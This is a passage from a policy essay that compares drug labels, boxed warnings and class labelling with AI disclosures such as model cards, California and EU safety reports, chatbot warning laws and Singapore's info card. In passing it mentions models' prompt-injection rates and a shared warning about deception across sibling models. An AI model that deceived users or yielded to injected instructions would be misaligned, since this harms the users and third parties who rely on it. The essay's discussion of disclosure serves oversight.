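The second trial had 219 participants, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. In the group without the box, 65% overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

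These effects are far too large to be chance. For the choice of heartburn drug, the difference is 37 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of approximately

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 109 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 122) ≈ 0.12

or 12 points either way. Without the box, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin between the two drugs, though some may have chosen neither.

The trials still leave many questions unanswered. They included only people aged 35 to 70 and excluded those who didn't speak English. Participants made a hypothetical choice, so we don't know whether the box would change what people actually take, or their health. One heartburn drug was also much better than the other, and a table helps less when two products are nearly equal. The researchers were testing their own invention, and by 2013 Schwartz and Woloshin were shareholders in Informulary, a company they had founded.

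Strong evidence that a format works evidently isn't enough to get a regulator to adopt it. Congress and an FDA advisory committee both asked FDA to consider adopting the drug facts box, but in 2013 Schwartz and Woloshin complained that the agency wanted at least three more years to study the evidence. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues, including Woloshin, were still asking for better information on benefits and uncertainties, and the regulated formats they described did not include the box.

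### Drug labels beside AI documents

The table compares the drug label with the model card as Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and with two of today's compulsory AI documents.

| | Drug label | Model card | California transparency report | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Manufacturer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Review before release | FDA approves the text | None | None | AI Office receives it but need not approve it |
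| Trigger | Application to sell a drug | Developer's choice | New or substantially modified frontier model | Model with systemic risk reaches the EU market |
| Fixed form | 17 sections in a set order | Nine suggested sections | Required subjects but no template | Required contents |
| Numbers against a comparator | Side-effect rates against a placebo or other control, where possible | Error rates for different groups | Not required | All relevant test results |
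| Updates | When new information makes it wrong, or when FDA orders a change | With each new version | With each substantial modification, as the developer defines it | When the case for release weakens, and every six months for the most capable models |
| Penalties | FDA enforcement, and lawsuits by injured patients | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

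In every column of the table, the company that sells the product writes the document. The drug label differs mainly in that FDA can refuse to let a company sell its drug until the text is acceptable. No American or European regulator has that kind of control over an AI safety report. The EU's Model Report comes closest to the drug label in how it is updated, but the public never sees most of it.

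### Where the analogy fails

A drug has a defined use and dose. Abilify's label can report that 25% of patients had akathisia because the trials gave known doses to people with a particular condition. A general-purpose model has no equivalent figure. Haiku 5.5's 7.1% rate for prompt injection depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and which protections are on, and it has little relevance for someone who only uses the model to sort their own notes.

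Doctors often prescribe drugs for conditions that the FDA hasn't approved them for. If such a use is common and dangerous, the Code of Federal Regulations allows the FDA to require a specific warning about it. A regulator could similarly ask AI developers to report on a few common uses, such as answering medical questions, whether or not the developers intended them.

Patients also usually get prescription drugs through a prescriber. Under the 1938 rules, labels were expected to use medical terms that ordinary people were unlikely to understand, because a doctor would explain them. A downstream provider choosing a model for its customers can play a similar role, as can a hospital's AI committee. Someone who uses a chatbot at home has no such intermediary, so a document modelled on the drug label would probably not help them much.

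A company revises a drug label mostly because people have learned more about the same chemical, whereas AI products themselves change quickly, sometimes under the same name, as GPT-5's fast model did in 2025. An AI model's label would therefore need a version number and test results for that version. Otherwise, it could accurately describe a model that nobody can use any more.

Misuse is the hardest problem for the analogy with drug labels. These labels have a section on abuse and dependence, but they mainly cover risks to the person who takes the drug, which a doctor can weigh against the benefit to that person. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims didn't choose to use the model and never saw its label, so warnings don't protect them. The attacker could also use details on the label, so some of them belong in a confidential file for the regulator.

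### Form and updating without approval

AI disclosures could reasonably use the drug label's format and updating rules even if governments never adopt drug-style approval. A half-page summary, fixed headings, a dated list of changes, a rate for comparison and a duty to say when nobody has tested something would all work without a regulator's approval. The federal form for AI in health care, since repealed, used several of these ideas without requiring the government to approve each tool.

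An AI regulator could also have FDA's power to order corrections. FDA uses it on drugs that are already on sale, so an AI regulator could use it on published safety reports without approving every model in advance. This would suit products that change monthly much better than a year-long review would. But FDA can use the power well because it has the trial data and a steady supply of side-effect reports. An AI regulator that saw only the published report would often be unable to tell that it was wrong.

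Some of the value that people credit to the standard format comes from the approval process. Section 6 of a drug label can list side effect rates because companies had to run trials before they could sell the drug. An AI developer that has run few tests will have little to put in the same template. Even FDA-approved labels have left out deaths and doubts that the agency knew about, so we should expect larger gaps when nobody checks the text.

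An official-looking format could also reassure people too much. Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* describes a 2011 trial by Schwartz and Woloshin in which 39% of participants wrongly believed that the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% that it approves only drugs without serious side effects. A short explanation that it takes time to establish whether a new drug is safe led more people to choose an older heartburn drug that worked equally well (53%, against 34% of those who got no explanation). If AI documents start to look like drug labels, they will need an equally plain statement that no regulator has approved the model.

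## One warning for a whole class of drugs

Both dangers are in Abilify's boxed warning because of class labelling, the practice of putting the same warning on every drug in a pharmacological class. FDA has used class labelling for antidepressants since 2004. It also used it for menopausal hormone therapy in 2003, but in November 2025 it decided that most of that warning had been a mistake.

### Why every antidepressant got the warning

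In October 2004, the FDA told the makers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young patients (*Suicidality in Children and Adolescents Being Treated With Antidepressant Medications*). The agency had pooled 24 short placebo-controlled trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 patients, none of whom died by suicide. According to The Hospitalist, the average risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was 4% on an antidepressant and 2% on a placebo.

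The evidence had limits. The trials were not designed to measure suicidal behaviour, so the analysis depended on whatever patients and doctors happened to report as side effects. Most of the reports concerned suicidal thoughts rather than attempts.

The results also varied from drug to drug. The Los Angeles Times' *FDA Panels Urge Strong Warnings on Antidepressants* reported that the advisory panels debated whether to exempt some of the nine drugs. The panels also debated whether to include older antidepressants and drugs that companies had yet to develop, and they decided that the warning should cover all of them. HealthDay's *FDA Backs Warnings on Antidepressants for Children* quoted FDA's reason, which was that the data were "not adequate to exclude any medication from an increased risk".

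Some rough arithmetic shows why. If the trials had divided their patients evenly, each drug would have had about 245 patients, with another 245 on a placebo. For a drug with the average risk, the 95% margin of error on the difference of two percentage points would be

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 245 + 0.02 × 0.98 / 245) ≈ 0.03

or three points either way. Taken alone, a typical drug could have been slightly safer than a placebo or considerably more dangerous than the average. With all 4,400 patients together, the margin shrinks to about one point, which is enough to show a risk for the group but doesn't show which drugs were responsible.

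Panel members also worried that if the warning covered only the newer drugs, doctors might switch patients to older ones with more side effects. Even so, eight of the 23 panellists voted against a boxed warning, according to Lenzer in *FDA panel urges "black box" warning for antidepressants*.

In May 2007 the FDA extended the warning to young adults up to age 24. It also began urging doctors to weigh the drugs' dangers against the danger of leaving depression untreated.

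Other countries followed. Japan ordered a single warning for all antidepressants in October 2007, and *Impact of class-level labelling change on prescriptions of antidepressants for adolescents* notes that drugs launched there later also carried it. Class labelling is attractive mainly because it puts a warning on a new drug before there has been time to find out whether the drug needs one.

### Fewer prescriptions and a disputed rise in poisonings

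*Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study of what happened next. It used insurance claims from 11 American health plans, covering about 7.5 million people. The study is an interrupted time series, which means it extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. It used the trend from 2000 to September 2003, skipped the next five quarters, when the warnings and most of the news coverage appeared, and followed prescriptions and poisonings until 2010.

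The claims data didn't record suicide attempts reliably, so the researchers instead counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs, mostly tranquillisers. The table shows the changes in the second year after the warnings, compared with the earlier trend, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Age | Antidepressant use | Poisonings | Change in poisonings per 100,000 people |
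|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | −31.0% | +21.7% (4.9% to 38.5%) | +2 |
| 18–29 | −24.3% | +33.7% (26.9% to 40.4%) | +4 |
| 30–64 | −14.5% | +5.2% (−6.5% to 16.9%) | +0.5, possibly chance |

Suicides did not change in any age group, in data that ran to 2008.

The evidence that prescriptions fell is convincing, and the fall extended well beyond the people the warning covered. In 2006 the boxed warning still applied only to children and adolescents, but use had fallen by a quarter among people aged 18 to 29 and by a seventh among older adults. The label may not have caused the whole decline, since newspapers ran alarming headlines at the same time. When FDA extended the warning in 2007 with a single further notice, prescriptions did not drop abruptly again.

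The rise in poisonings is much less certain. It amounts to about 77 extra cases among 2.5 million young people, though it sounds large as a percentage. It also doesn't closely match the fall in prescriptions. Antidepressant use fell by 35% among adolescent girls, whose poisonings barely changed, and by 26% among boys, whose poisonings doubled. If untreated depression were causing the poisonings, we would expect at least some increase among girls. When the researchers counted poisonings by any drug, the increase among young adults disappeared, though a smaller one remained among adolescents.

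Critics mostly attacked the substitute measure. Mark Olfson, a psychiatrist, told Psychiatry Online (2014) that most suicide attempts by young people don't involve psychotropic drugs and that most poisonings with those drugs aren't suicide attempts. He suggested that growing misuse of stimulants might explain the rise. Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael wrote in a letter, reproduced on the blog 1boringoldman, that they had checked five national sources of data and found no increase in attempts. Barber and Miller had co-written the paper that Lu's team cited to justify the measure.

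Lu, Simon and Soumerai (2014), in *Authors' reply to Olfson and Schoenbaum, Nardo, Bartlett, Moore, Case, Gøtzsche*, conceded that the measure was an "imperfect proxy". In three health systems with better records, it caught roughly 30% to 60% of suicide attempts. Between 62% and 80% of the adolescent poisonings were deliberate overdoses. If the 22 extra adolescent cases were like the rest, 14 to 18 of them would have been suicide attempts. But Olfson argued that the extra cases might be different.

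They also point out in their reply that even if a drug does increase the risk of suicide attempts, a warning about it won't necessarily reduce them. Even an accurate warning can do harm, depending on how doctors and patients react, and the same is true of safety warnings in general.

### The 2024 review and the warning's defenders

Ten years later, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the research in *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024). Of the 34 studies they found, 11 met their standards for limiting bias. They concluded that mental health care had declined after the warnings, and that drug poisonings and suicide deaths had then increased markedly. They want FDA to replace the boxed warning with an ordinary one.

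In *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, Howell counts 35 findings of unintended or adverse outcomes, eight neutral findings and none that showed the intended benefit. The count somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because 43 findings from 11 studies are not 43 independent tests. The review also isn't independent of the 2014 study, since Soumerai was a senior member of the team behind it. The review's conclusion about deaths conflicts with that study, which found no change in suicides.

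FDA wanted doctors to watch young patients closely after prescribing an antidepressant. The most damaging result, which Howell reports, is that doctors saw fewer than 5% of these patients as often as FDA advised, the same proportion as before the warning. Only one study in the review measured this, but if it is right, the warning discouraged treatment without making the remaining treatment safer.

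Spielmans and colleagues defend the warning in *Duty to Warn* (2020). They argue that it did what FDA intended by making doctors more careful with drugs that carried a real risk. They cite research that found young people with newly diagnosed depression became more likely to get psychotherapy, and that antidepressant use returned to its earlier level within five years. But Lu's team found that use by adolescents was still below its 2004 level in 2010, so estimates of how long the decline lasted depend on the data used. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found only temporary falls in Britain and the Netherlands, where use of the main type of antidepressant doubled between 2000 and 2010.

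Goodman and Storch (2020), in a commentary also titled *Duty to Warn*, praise this defence but point out that most of the evidence on both sides is correlational. Goodman chaired the FDA committee that recommended the warning. John Campo, a child psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins, told The Hospitalist that he still believes in "a small, but real risk", although he partly wishes the warning had been less dramatic.

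Regulators haven't settled the matter either. Pies (2026) concludes in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that studies of individual patients show no increase in completed suicide among the young and a protective effect in adults. Six days before that article appeared, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new safety information for antidepressants. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Antidepressants* (2026), the measures cover all patients, not only young ones.

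### Hormone therapy and the wrong product

The antidepressant warning at least rested on trials of nine drugs, whereas the warning on menopausal hormone therapy rested largely on the Women's Health Initiative, a federally funded study that tested particular hormone pills. In 2002 the study stopped a major trial after finding more breast cancer, heart disease, stroke and blood clots among women taking oestrogen with a progestogen. The next year, the FDA added boxed warnings to products containing these hormones, including patches, creams and vaginal tablets that the study had not tested.

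The women in the study were also older, at 63 on average, according to Manatt's *FDA Initiates Removal of Warnings on Hormone Replacement Therapy* (2025). American women reach menopause at 51 on average, so the typical participant was about 12 years older than a woman seeking help with her first hot flashes. The FDA now says that women who start hormone therapy within ten years of menopause have fewer fractures and a lower overall death rate.

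Critics had their strongest case with low-dose vaginal oestrogen, which treats dryness and similar complaints. It works mainly where a woman applies it, and very little reaches the rest of the body. A pill sends hormones through the bloodstream, so its effects on the heart or brain are poor evidence about the effects of a vaginal cream. A woman reading the cream's label could not tell that the frightening figures came from a different product.

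The warnings probably reduced use, but we can't tell by how much, since the trial had made headlines before the boxes appeared. The FDA (2026) says that about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020. About 41 million American women were aged 45 to 64 that year, so roughly one in 20 received one. Many of the others presumably didn't need or want treatment.

On November 10, 2025, the FDA asked companies to remove cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warning on hormone therapies for menopause, after an expert panel it had convened in July recommended the change (Eglovitch, *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*, 2025). The first six products got new labels on February 12, 2026, by which time 29 companies had submitted changes. Three more oestrogen patches got theirs on October 30 (EconoTimes, *FDA Revises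 Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches*, 2026).

Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) reports that the FDA kept the risks of breast cancer and cardiovascular disease in the ordinary warnings section. Oestrogen-only products that act throughout the body also keep a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining. The boxed warning now depends on the product, as critics of the class warning had wanted.

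Most objections were about how FDA made and presented the decision. AP (2025) reported that some experts opposed any change without a careful and transparent process. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, had praised hormone therapy in a book before taking the job, and at the announcement he cited figures suggesting that it prevents heart disease and Alzheimer's disease. JoAnn Manson of Harvard Medical School welcomed the new labels but told AP that the evidence for such broad benefits was less conclusive than Makary made it sound. The American Society of Clinical Oncology, quoted by Consultant360, warned that women who have had breast cancer should still not take hormones that circulate through the body.

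Another reasonable objection is that the change was too broad. FDA removed the same three risks from the boxed warnings for vaginal creams and pills, but the argument about creams doesn't apply to pills, which the original trial tested. FDA also has better grounds for removing the risks for younger women than for women in their sixties, yet both groups get the same label.

By September 2026, demand for hormone patches exceeded supply (Miller, 2026, *Surging demand for menopause patches prompts FDA action*). This fits the idea that the warning had put women off, but the government had also spent months promoting the treatment.

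### When a shared warning is worth having

An invented example shows the trade-off. Drugs A and B belong to the same class, and 10,000 people take each. Studies show that A causes a serious reaction in 100 patients (1%), and that a boxed warning prevents 60 of these cases because doctors look for early signs. Nobody has studied B.

Putting the same warning on B would frighten 2,000 patients away from treatment, and 1% of them, or 20 people, would come to serious harm from their untreated illness. If p is the probability that B is as dangerous as A, and B is otherwise safe, the number of people the warning on B spares from serious harm is, on average,

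60p − 20

so the warning does more good than harm if p is above one third. If a study then shows that B is safe, p falls to zero and the warning harms 20 people for nothing. It can also hurt patients on A, 40 of whom still have the reaction. If half of A's patients would have switched to B had the labels shown the difference, the shared wording costs about 20 more people a reaction they could have avoided.

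In 2004, FDA had good reason to think p was high for an antidepressant it knew little about. The 60 was harder to justify, because a warning that doesn't change how doctors monitor patients can prevent harm only by keeping people off the drug. For vaginal oestrogen, p was low from the start, but FDA still took 22 years to begin removing the warning.

Regulators can also choose the wrong class. The weight-loss drugs Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound carried a warning about suicidal thoughts because of reports about older, unrelated weight-loss medicines. Kuntz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Removal of Suicidal Behavior and Ideation Warning From GLP-1 RAs* that related diabetes drugs had no such warning. Semaglutide could therefore come with or without the warning, depending on what it was for. FDA asked companies to remove the warning in January 2026, after pooling more than 90 studies with nearly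 108,000 patients, according to BioSpace's *FDA Asks Novo, Lilly To Remove Suicide Warnings*. That is about 24 times as many patients as it had data on when it put a boxed warning on antidepressants.

Sibling AI models resemble a drug class when a risk has the same cause in each, so one warning about deception could reasonably cover both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The resemblance is much weaker for risks that depend on a model's size, safeguards or access. For example, a buyer choosing between Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 could not tell from a shared warning about prompt injection that their risks differ. Developers also have less excuse than drug makers for not knowing whether a smaller model shares the flagship's risks, because they can usually run the flagship's tests on it before release, while a drug trial can take years.

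## Risk warnings shown to chatbot users

Chatbot users see warnings in the window where they type. The most familiar is a line constantly displayed near the text box, which in ChatGPT has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Other messages tell users that they are talking to an AI, and companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, repeat this during long conversations. Developers chose to add the line about mistakes, while legislators have focused on making sure people know that the chatbot isn't human.

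### What the laws require

New York's rule on AI companions is a single sentence, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is longer and treats minors differently. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and covers far more than AI companions. Iowa's 2026 law, described in Biometric Update's *Iowa law puts labeling, AI reminder requirements on conversational chatbots*, took effect in July, but the state won't enforce it until July 2027.

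| Law | Who must get the message | Message | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | All users of AI companions | The user is not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours |
| California SB 243 | Anyone who could reasonably mistake the companion for a human | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human | Not specified |
| California SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | The chatbot is AI; take a break | Break reminder at least every three hours |
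| EU Article 50 | People dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious | They are interacting with AI; no set wording | By the first interaction |
| Iowa | Anyone who could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human | The chatbot is AI | Always visible, or every three hours |

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required the three-hour reminders for every user. Legislators narrowed that requirement, and the bill lost some supporters because of this and other amendments, according to a California Legislature analysis. In California, someone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. In New York, users can't sue, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

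Most people who use a companion app already know that it is software. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, Assembly member Alex Bores says that users start to treat it like a human anyway, and that a reminder interrupts the growing attachment. He may be right, but New York requires a reminder only every three hours. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening will see the notice at the start and never get a reminder.

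SB 243 also requires companies to disclose that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". A parent would not learn from this warning which minors or why. California's social media warning is much stronger. Its wording, given in Frankfurt Kurnit's *California enacts landmark age verification social media warning and AI chatbot*, includes "significant mental health harms". After three hours of use, the warning must fill at least 75% of the screen for 30 seconds.

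The chatbot laws passed in 2026 don't appear to include a comparable health warning. Washington and Oregon require notices that a companion is AI, while Tennessee bans AI systems from posing as licensed mental health professionals (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Legislators evidently don't expect notices alone to protect children, since other new laws restrict the product itself. Colorado prohibits rewards that encourage minors to keep chatting (Colorado Politics, *Colorado governor signs new regulations on AI chatbots for minors*, 2026), and California limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). From January 2027, New York will bar chatbots from leading minors to believe that they are human or have emotions (text quoted in Geo News, *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots*,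 2026).

### Singapore's info card

Singapore has tried to give users more than a one-line warning. In *Opening Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the Personal Data Protection Week* (2024), the digital minister announced that new guidelines would recommend telling users about an AI product's data, test results and remaining risks. She compared this to the leaflet in a box of over-the-counter medicine. Almost two years later, the government was still discussing "nutrition labels" with technology companies. Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore in talks with tech firms about adding ‘nutrition labels’ to AI* (2026) quotes Teo as saying that the government might start with a voluntary scheme and see how well the labels worked.

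The result, in July 2026, was a voluntary "chatbot info card". IMDA's *Transparency Guidelines for Generative AI Chatbots*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, asks for information in four areas:

- what the chatbot can and cannot do
- how reliable and safe it is
- what happens to users' data
- how to report a problem

Each area needs at least one concrete statement that users can act on, such as a warning to check facts before making an important decision. A general assurance like "We take safety seriously" doesn't count. The company should also display a short safety statement, with a link to the card, when someone first uses the chatbot.

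A company can publish one card for a family of related chatbots if it highlights the differences and explains how users can tell which one they have. This would have helped ChatGPT users who were switched to a mini model in 2025 after reaching their usage limit. But the company may not need to update the card after a minor model upgrade, and it decides which upgrades are minor.

The card is narrower than Teo's original plan. It covers only chatbots, and companies can describe their testing in words without publishing scores. Google, Meta, the bank DBS and Singapore Airlines are among the companies that intend to use the guidelines "as a reference" over the next six to 12 months, according to The Star's *AI chatbot providers urged to display 'info cards'* (2026). That is a weaker commitment than promising to publish a card. Teo's ministry, MDDI, was asked in parliament about compulsory disclosure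 for sensitive uses such as health care. It replied that the guidelines were a voluntary baseline and that it would consider further factors. It is too early to know whether users read the cards.

### Fewer disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots used to put some warnings in the answers themselves. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each, and counted the answers that explicitly said the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

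| Year of model | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake could easily be dangerous.

Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05% for questions about medical images, but the second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of chest X-rays and over a quarter of mammograms and skin photographs, and a simple average of the four 2025 models is about 10%. The evidence for a decline in disclaimers is stronger for text questions.

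The researchers want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but their study didn't test whether disclaimers protect patients. It also didn't count advice to see a doctor, which is probably more useful to a sick person than "I am an AI". The researchers used the models through their programming interfaces, so they missed any warning that an app displays around the answer.

### Experiments on warnings about mistakes

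The most direct test of ChatGPT's standing warning that it can make mistakes found no effect. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other. Half of the students saw the warning prominently displayed. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

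The trial is less conclusive than its title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave the advice about half as much weight as people gave advice in earlier research, which left little room for a warning to make them more sceptical. Because both diagnoses were plausible, the trial couldn't show whether the warning helps people catch a clear error.

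Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did test that. They had 400 Americans answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had made good or bad at random, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. The researchers measured how well people told good advice from bad with the ratio

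share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

where 1 means that they couldn't tell at all. On the logic questions, the reminder cut the share of bad advice that people followed from 56% to 44%, while the share of good advice they followed went from 66% to 71%. The ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). On the jars it did not change significantly.

This result is encouraging, but it was the only significant one among the paper's 12 comparisons of that ratio, so it could be due to chance. Participants also saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last in long-term use.

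A third experiment adds little. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short pieces of advice with disclaimers in different places, and found no significant difference in the disclaimers' rated influence. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as the 3.40 for a disclaimer in bold, so the question clearly didn't measure what it was meant to. The title's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence is based on a few written comments.

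In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the wider research and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. They also doubt that disclaimers protect companies much. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

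### Habituation, overload and Proposition 65

People stop noticing a message that keeps appearing without consequences, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues found that phone users paid less and less attention to app permission warnings over three weeks, though warnings that changed their appearance kept more of their effect. ChatGPT always displays the same warning, whether the user asks for a poem or a drug dose.

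Overload is a different problem, in which people get more information than they can use. It is central to the case that two American law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, made against compulsory disclosure in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that disclosure appeals to legislators because it is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it, but that it works only if a long chain holds. Legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must notice it, understand it and use it well. With invented figures, if 30% of users notice a warning, half of those understand it and a fifth of those act on it, the warning changes the behaviour of

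0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3%

of users. Shortening one document doesn't solve the problem, because the same person also faces privacy policies, loan terms and medical consent forms.

California's Proposition 65, passed by voters in 1986, is the standard example of overwarning. Businesses with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals linked to cancer or reproductive harm. For chemicals that cause cancer, a warning is required at the level that would cause one extra case among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. Almost anyone can sue a business that fails to warn, while an unnecessary sign costs very little, so many businesses put one up to be safe. The signs appear in car parks, hotels and restaurants. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms during roasting, but a year later the state exempted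 coffee because it didn't pose a significant cancer risk. Shoppers who see the warning everywhere can't use it to choose a safer product.

The law has still done some good by leading companies to change their products. Coca-Cola and Pepsi, for instance, changed how their caramel colouring was made after California listed a chemical in it. That worked because a company could avoid the label by making its product safer. Developers have no such way to avoid a warning that their chatbot makes mistakes, because every chatbot does. A help desk could display the same warning whether it used GPT-5's flagship or the much less accurate nano version.

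### Warnings that are specific and well timed

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is much less convincing for warnings that appear only in response to a particular danger. *Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, covers more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent websites, and a quarter of Chrome's. These warnings block the page before any harm occurs and offer an easy way back. But users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates, which are often false alarms.

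The evidence for AI is similar, though thinner. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people who learned where an AI system tended to fail became better at spotting its errors and deciding when to rely on it, across three kinds of task. Citing sources also tends to reduce reliance on wrong answers, because it makes answers easier to check. Explanations without sources can make people trust right and wrong answers alike.

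Warnings are more useful when they are targeted. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and 50 of the answers are wrong. A warning under every answer would be a false alarm 95% of the time. If the company instead puts a warning on the 100 riskiest answers, and these include 40 of the errors, a user who checks them will find something wrong 40% of the time, which is often enough to make checking worthwhile. But the other ten errors carry no warning, and the user may trust them more as a result.

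A developer can write warnings like these only if it knows where each model fails, and not just the flagship.

### Risks that users can't do anything about

Users can act on a warning about errors. Someone who learns that a chatbot invents legal citations can look them up, and courts have penalised lawyers who didn't. People warned about dependence can take a break or limit a child's use, although someone already attached to a companion chatbot may find that very hard. Users also have some control over prompt injection. If they are warned just before an AI agent opens an inbox, they can withdraw its permission to send money.

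Users can do little about a warning that the model could help a stranger build a biological weapon. They can't see what other customers ask or strengthen the developer's filters, and giving up the chatbot wouldn't stop the stranger. The information might reasonably affect how they vote or which company they buy from, but they would need to compare developers, and a sentence in the chat window won't let them do that. If every chatbot carried the same sentence, people would soon ignore it, and might pay less attention to the warnings they can use. It could also frighten some people away from a harmless and useful product, much as the class-wide warnings on hormone therapy probably did.

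Developers, regulators and outside researchers can do something about this risk, but they need documentation, not a warning in a chat window.

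## What a standard disclosure for a model family would contain

Most people in this debate agree that developers should document their models, but they disagree about which models need documentation and who should decide its form. They hold roughly four positions.

### Who wants what

Some want a separate report for every product. The inventors of the model card wanted a new card of a page or two for each release. Some researchers who study AI agents argue, in University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that a report on the model isn't enough, because an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect its safety. Of the 13 most autonomous agents they examined, only four came with any safety tests of the agent itself.

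Even campaigners mostly focus on flagship models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies and judged their risk testing on their current flagships. Its main recommendations include measurable risk limits and independent audits, but not reports on smaller models.

Others would scale the duties to a developer's size or a model's power. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* set out a short draft law on these lines. It would cover only large developers of frontier models. They would have to

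- publish a safety framework and certify that they follow it,
- publish a system card when they deploy a new model or add "a substantial and new capability" to an old one, and
- identify and justify anything they redact.

An attorney general could seek penalties for serious violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct them. The draft doesn't settle whether "a new model" includes a large developer's small models.

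The company gave its reasons in Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It wanted to spare start-ups, and suggested a cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending. It also opposed rigid government standards because testing methods go out of date "within months". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports SB 53 for similar reasons, but warns that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. If so, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched in four years with

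10²⁶ ÷ 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

operations, which is far below California's threshold.

Anthropic has since moved towards a third position, a shared report for all of a developer's models. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to outsiders. A model would need its own system card only if it went on general release and was either materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or less well protected than one of similar or greater ability. Anthropic already does much of this voluntarily. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it commits to a report every three to six months and says it will probably analyse similar models together to avoid repetition, with a justification for each grouping.

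The fourth position is to keep the format voluntary until testing matures. Singapore's government comes closest to this with its chatbot info card, which it calls a voluntary baseline. Industry groups made a milder argument in Europe, opposing detailed and repetitive reporting but not all disclosure. Anthropic and the Reason Foundation also think the tests are immature, but say the law should require publication and leave the details flexible. Anthropic argues that companies could otherwise withdraw their disclosures as models become more powerful. This is a reasonable worry, since the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous.

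A shared report with a short, required page for each model seems the best of these options. It avoids three nearly identical system cards and still covers the small models that a threshold would miss.

### When people act on disclosed facts

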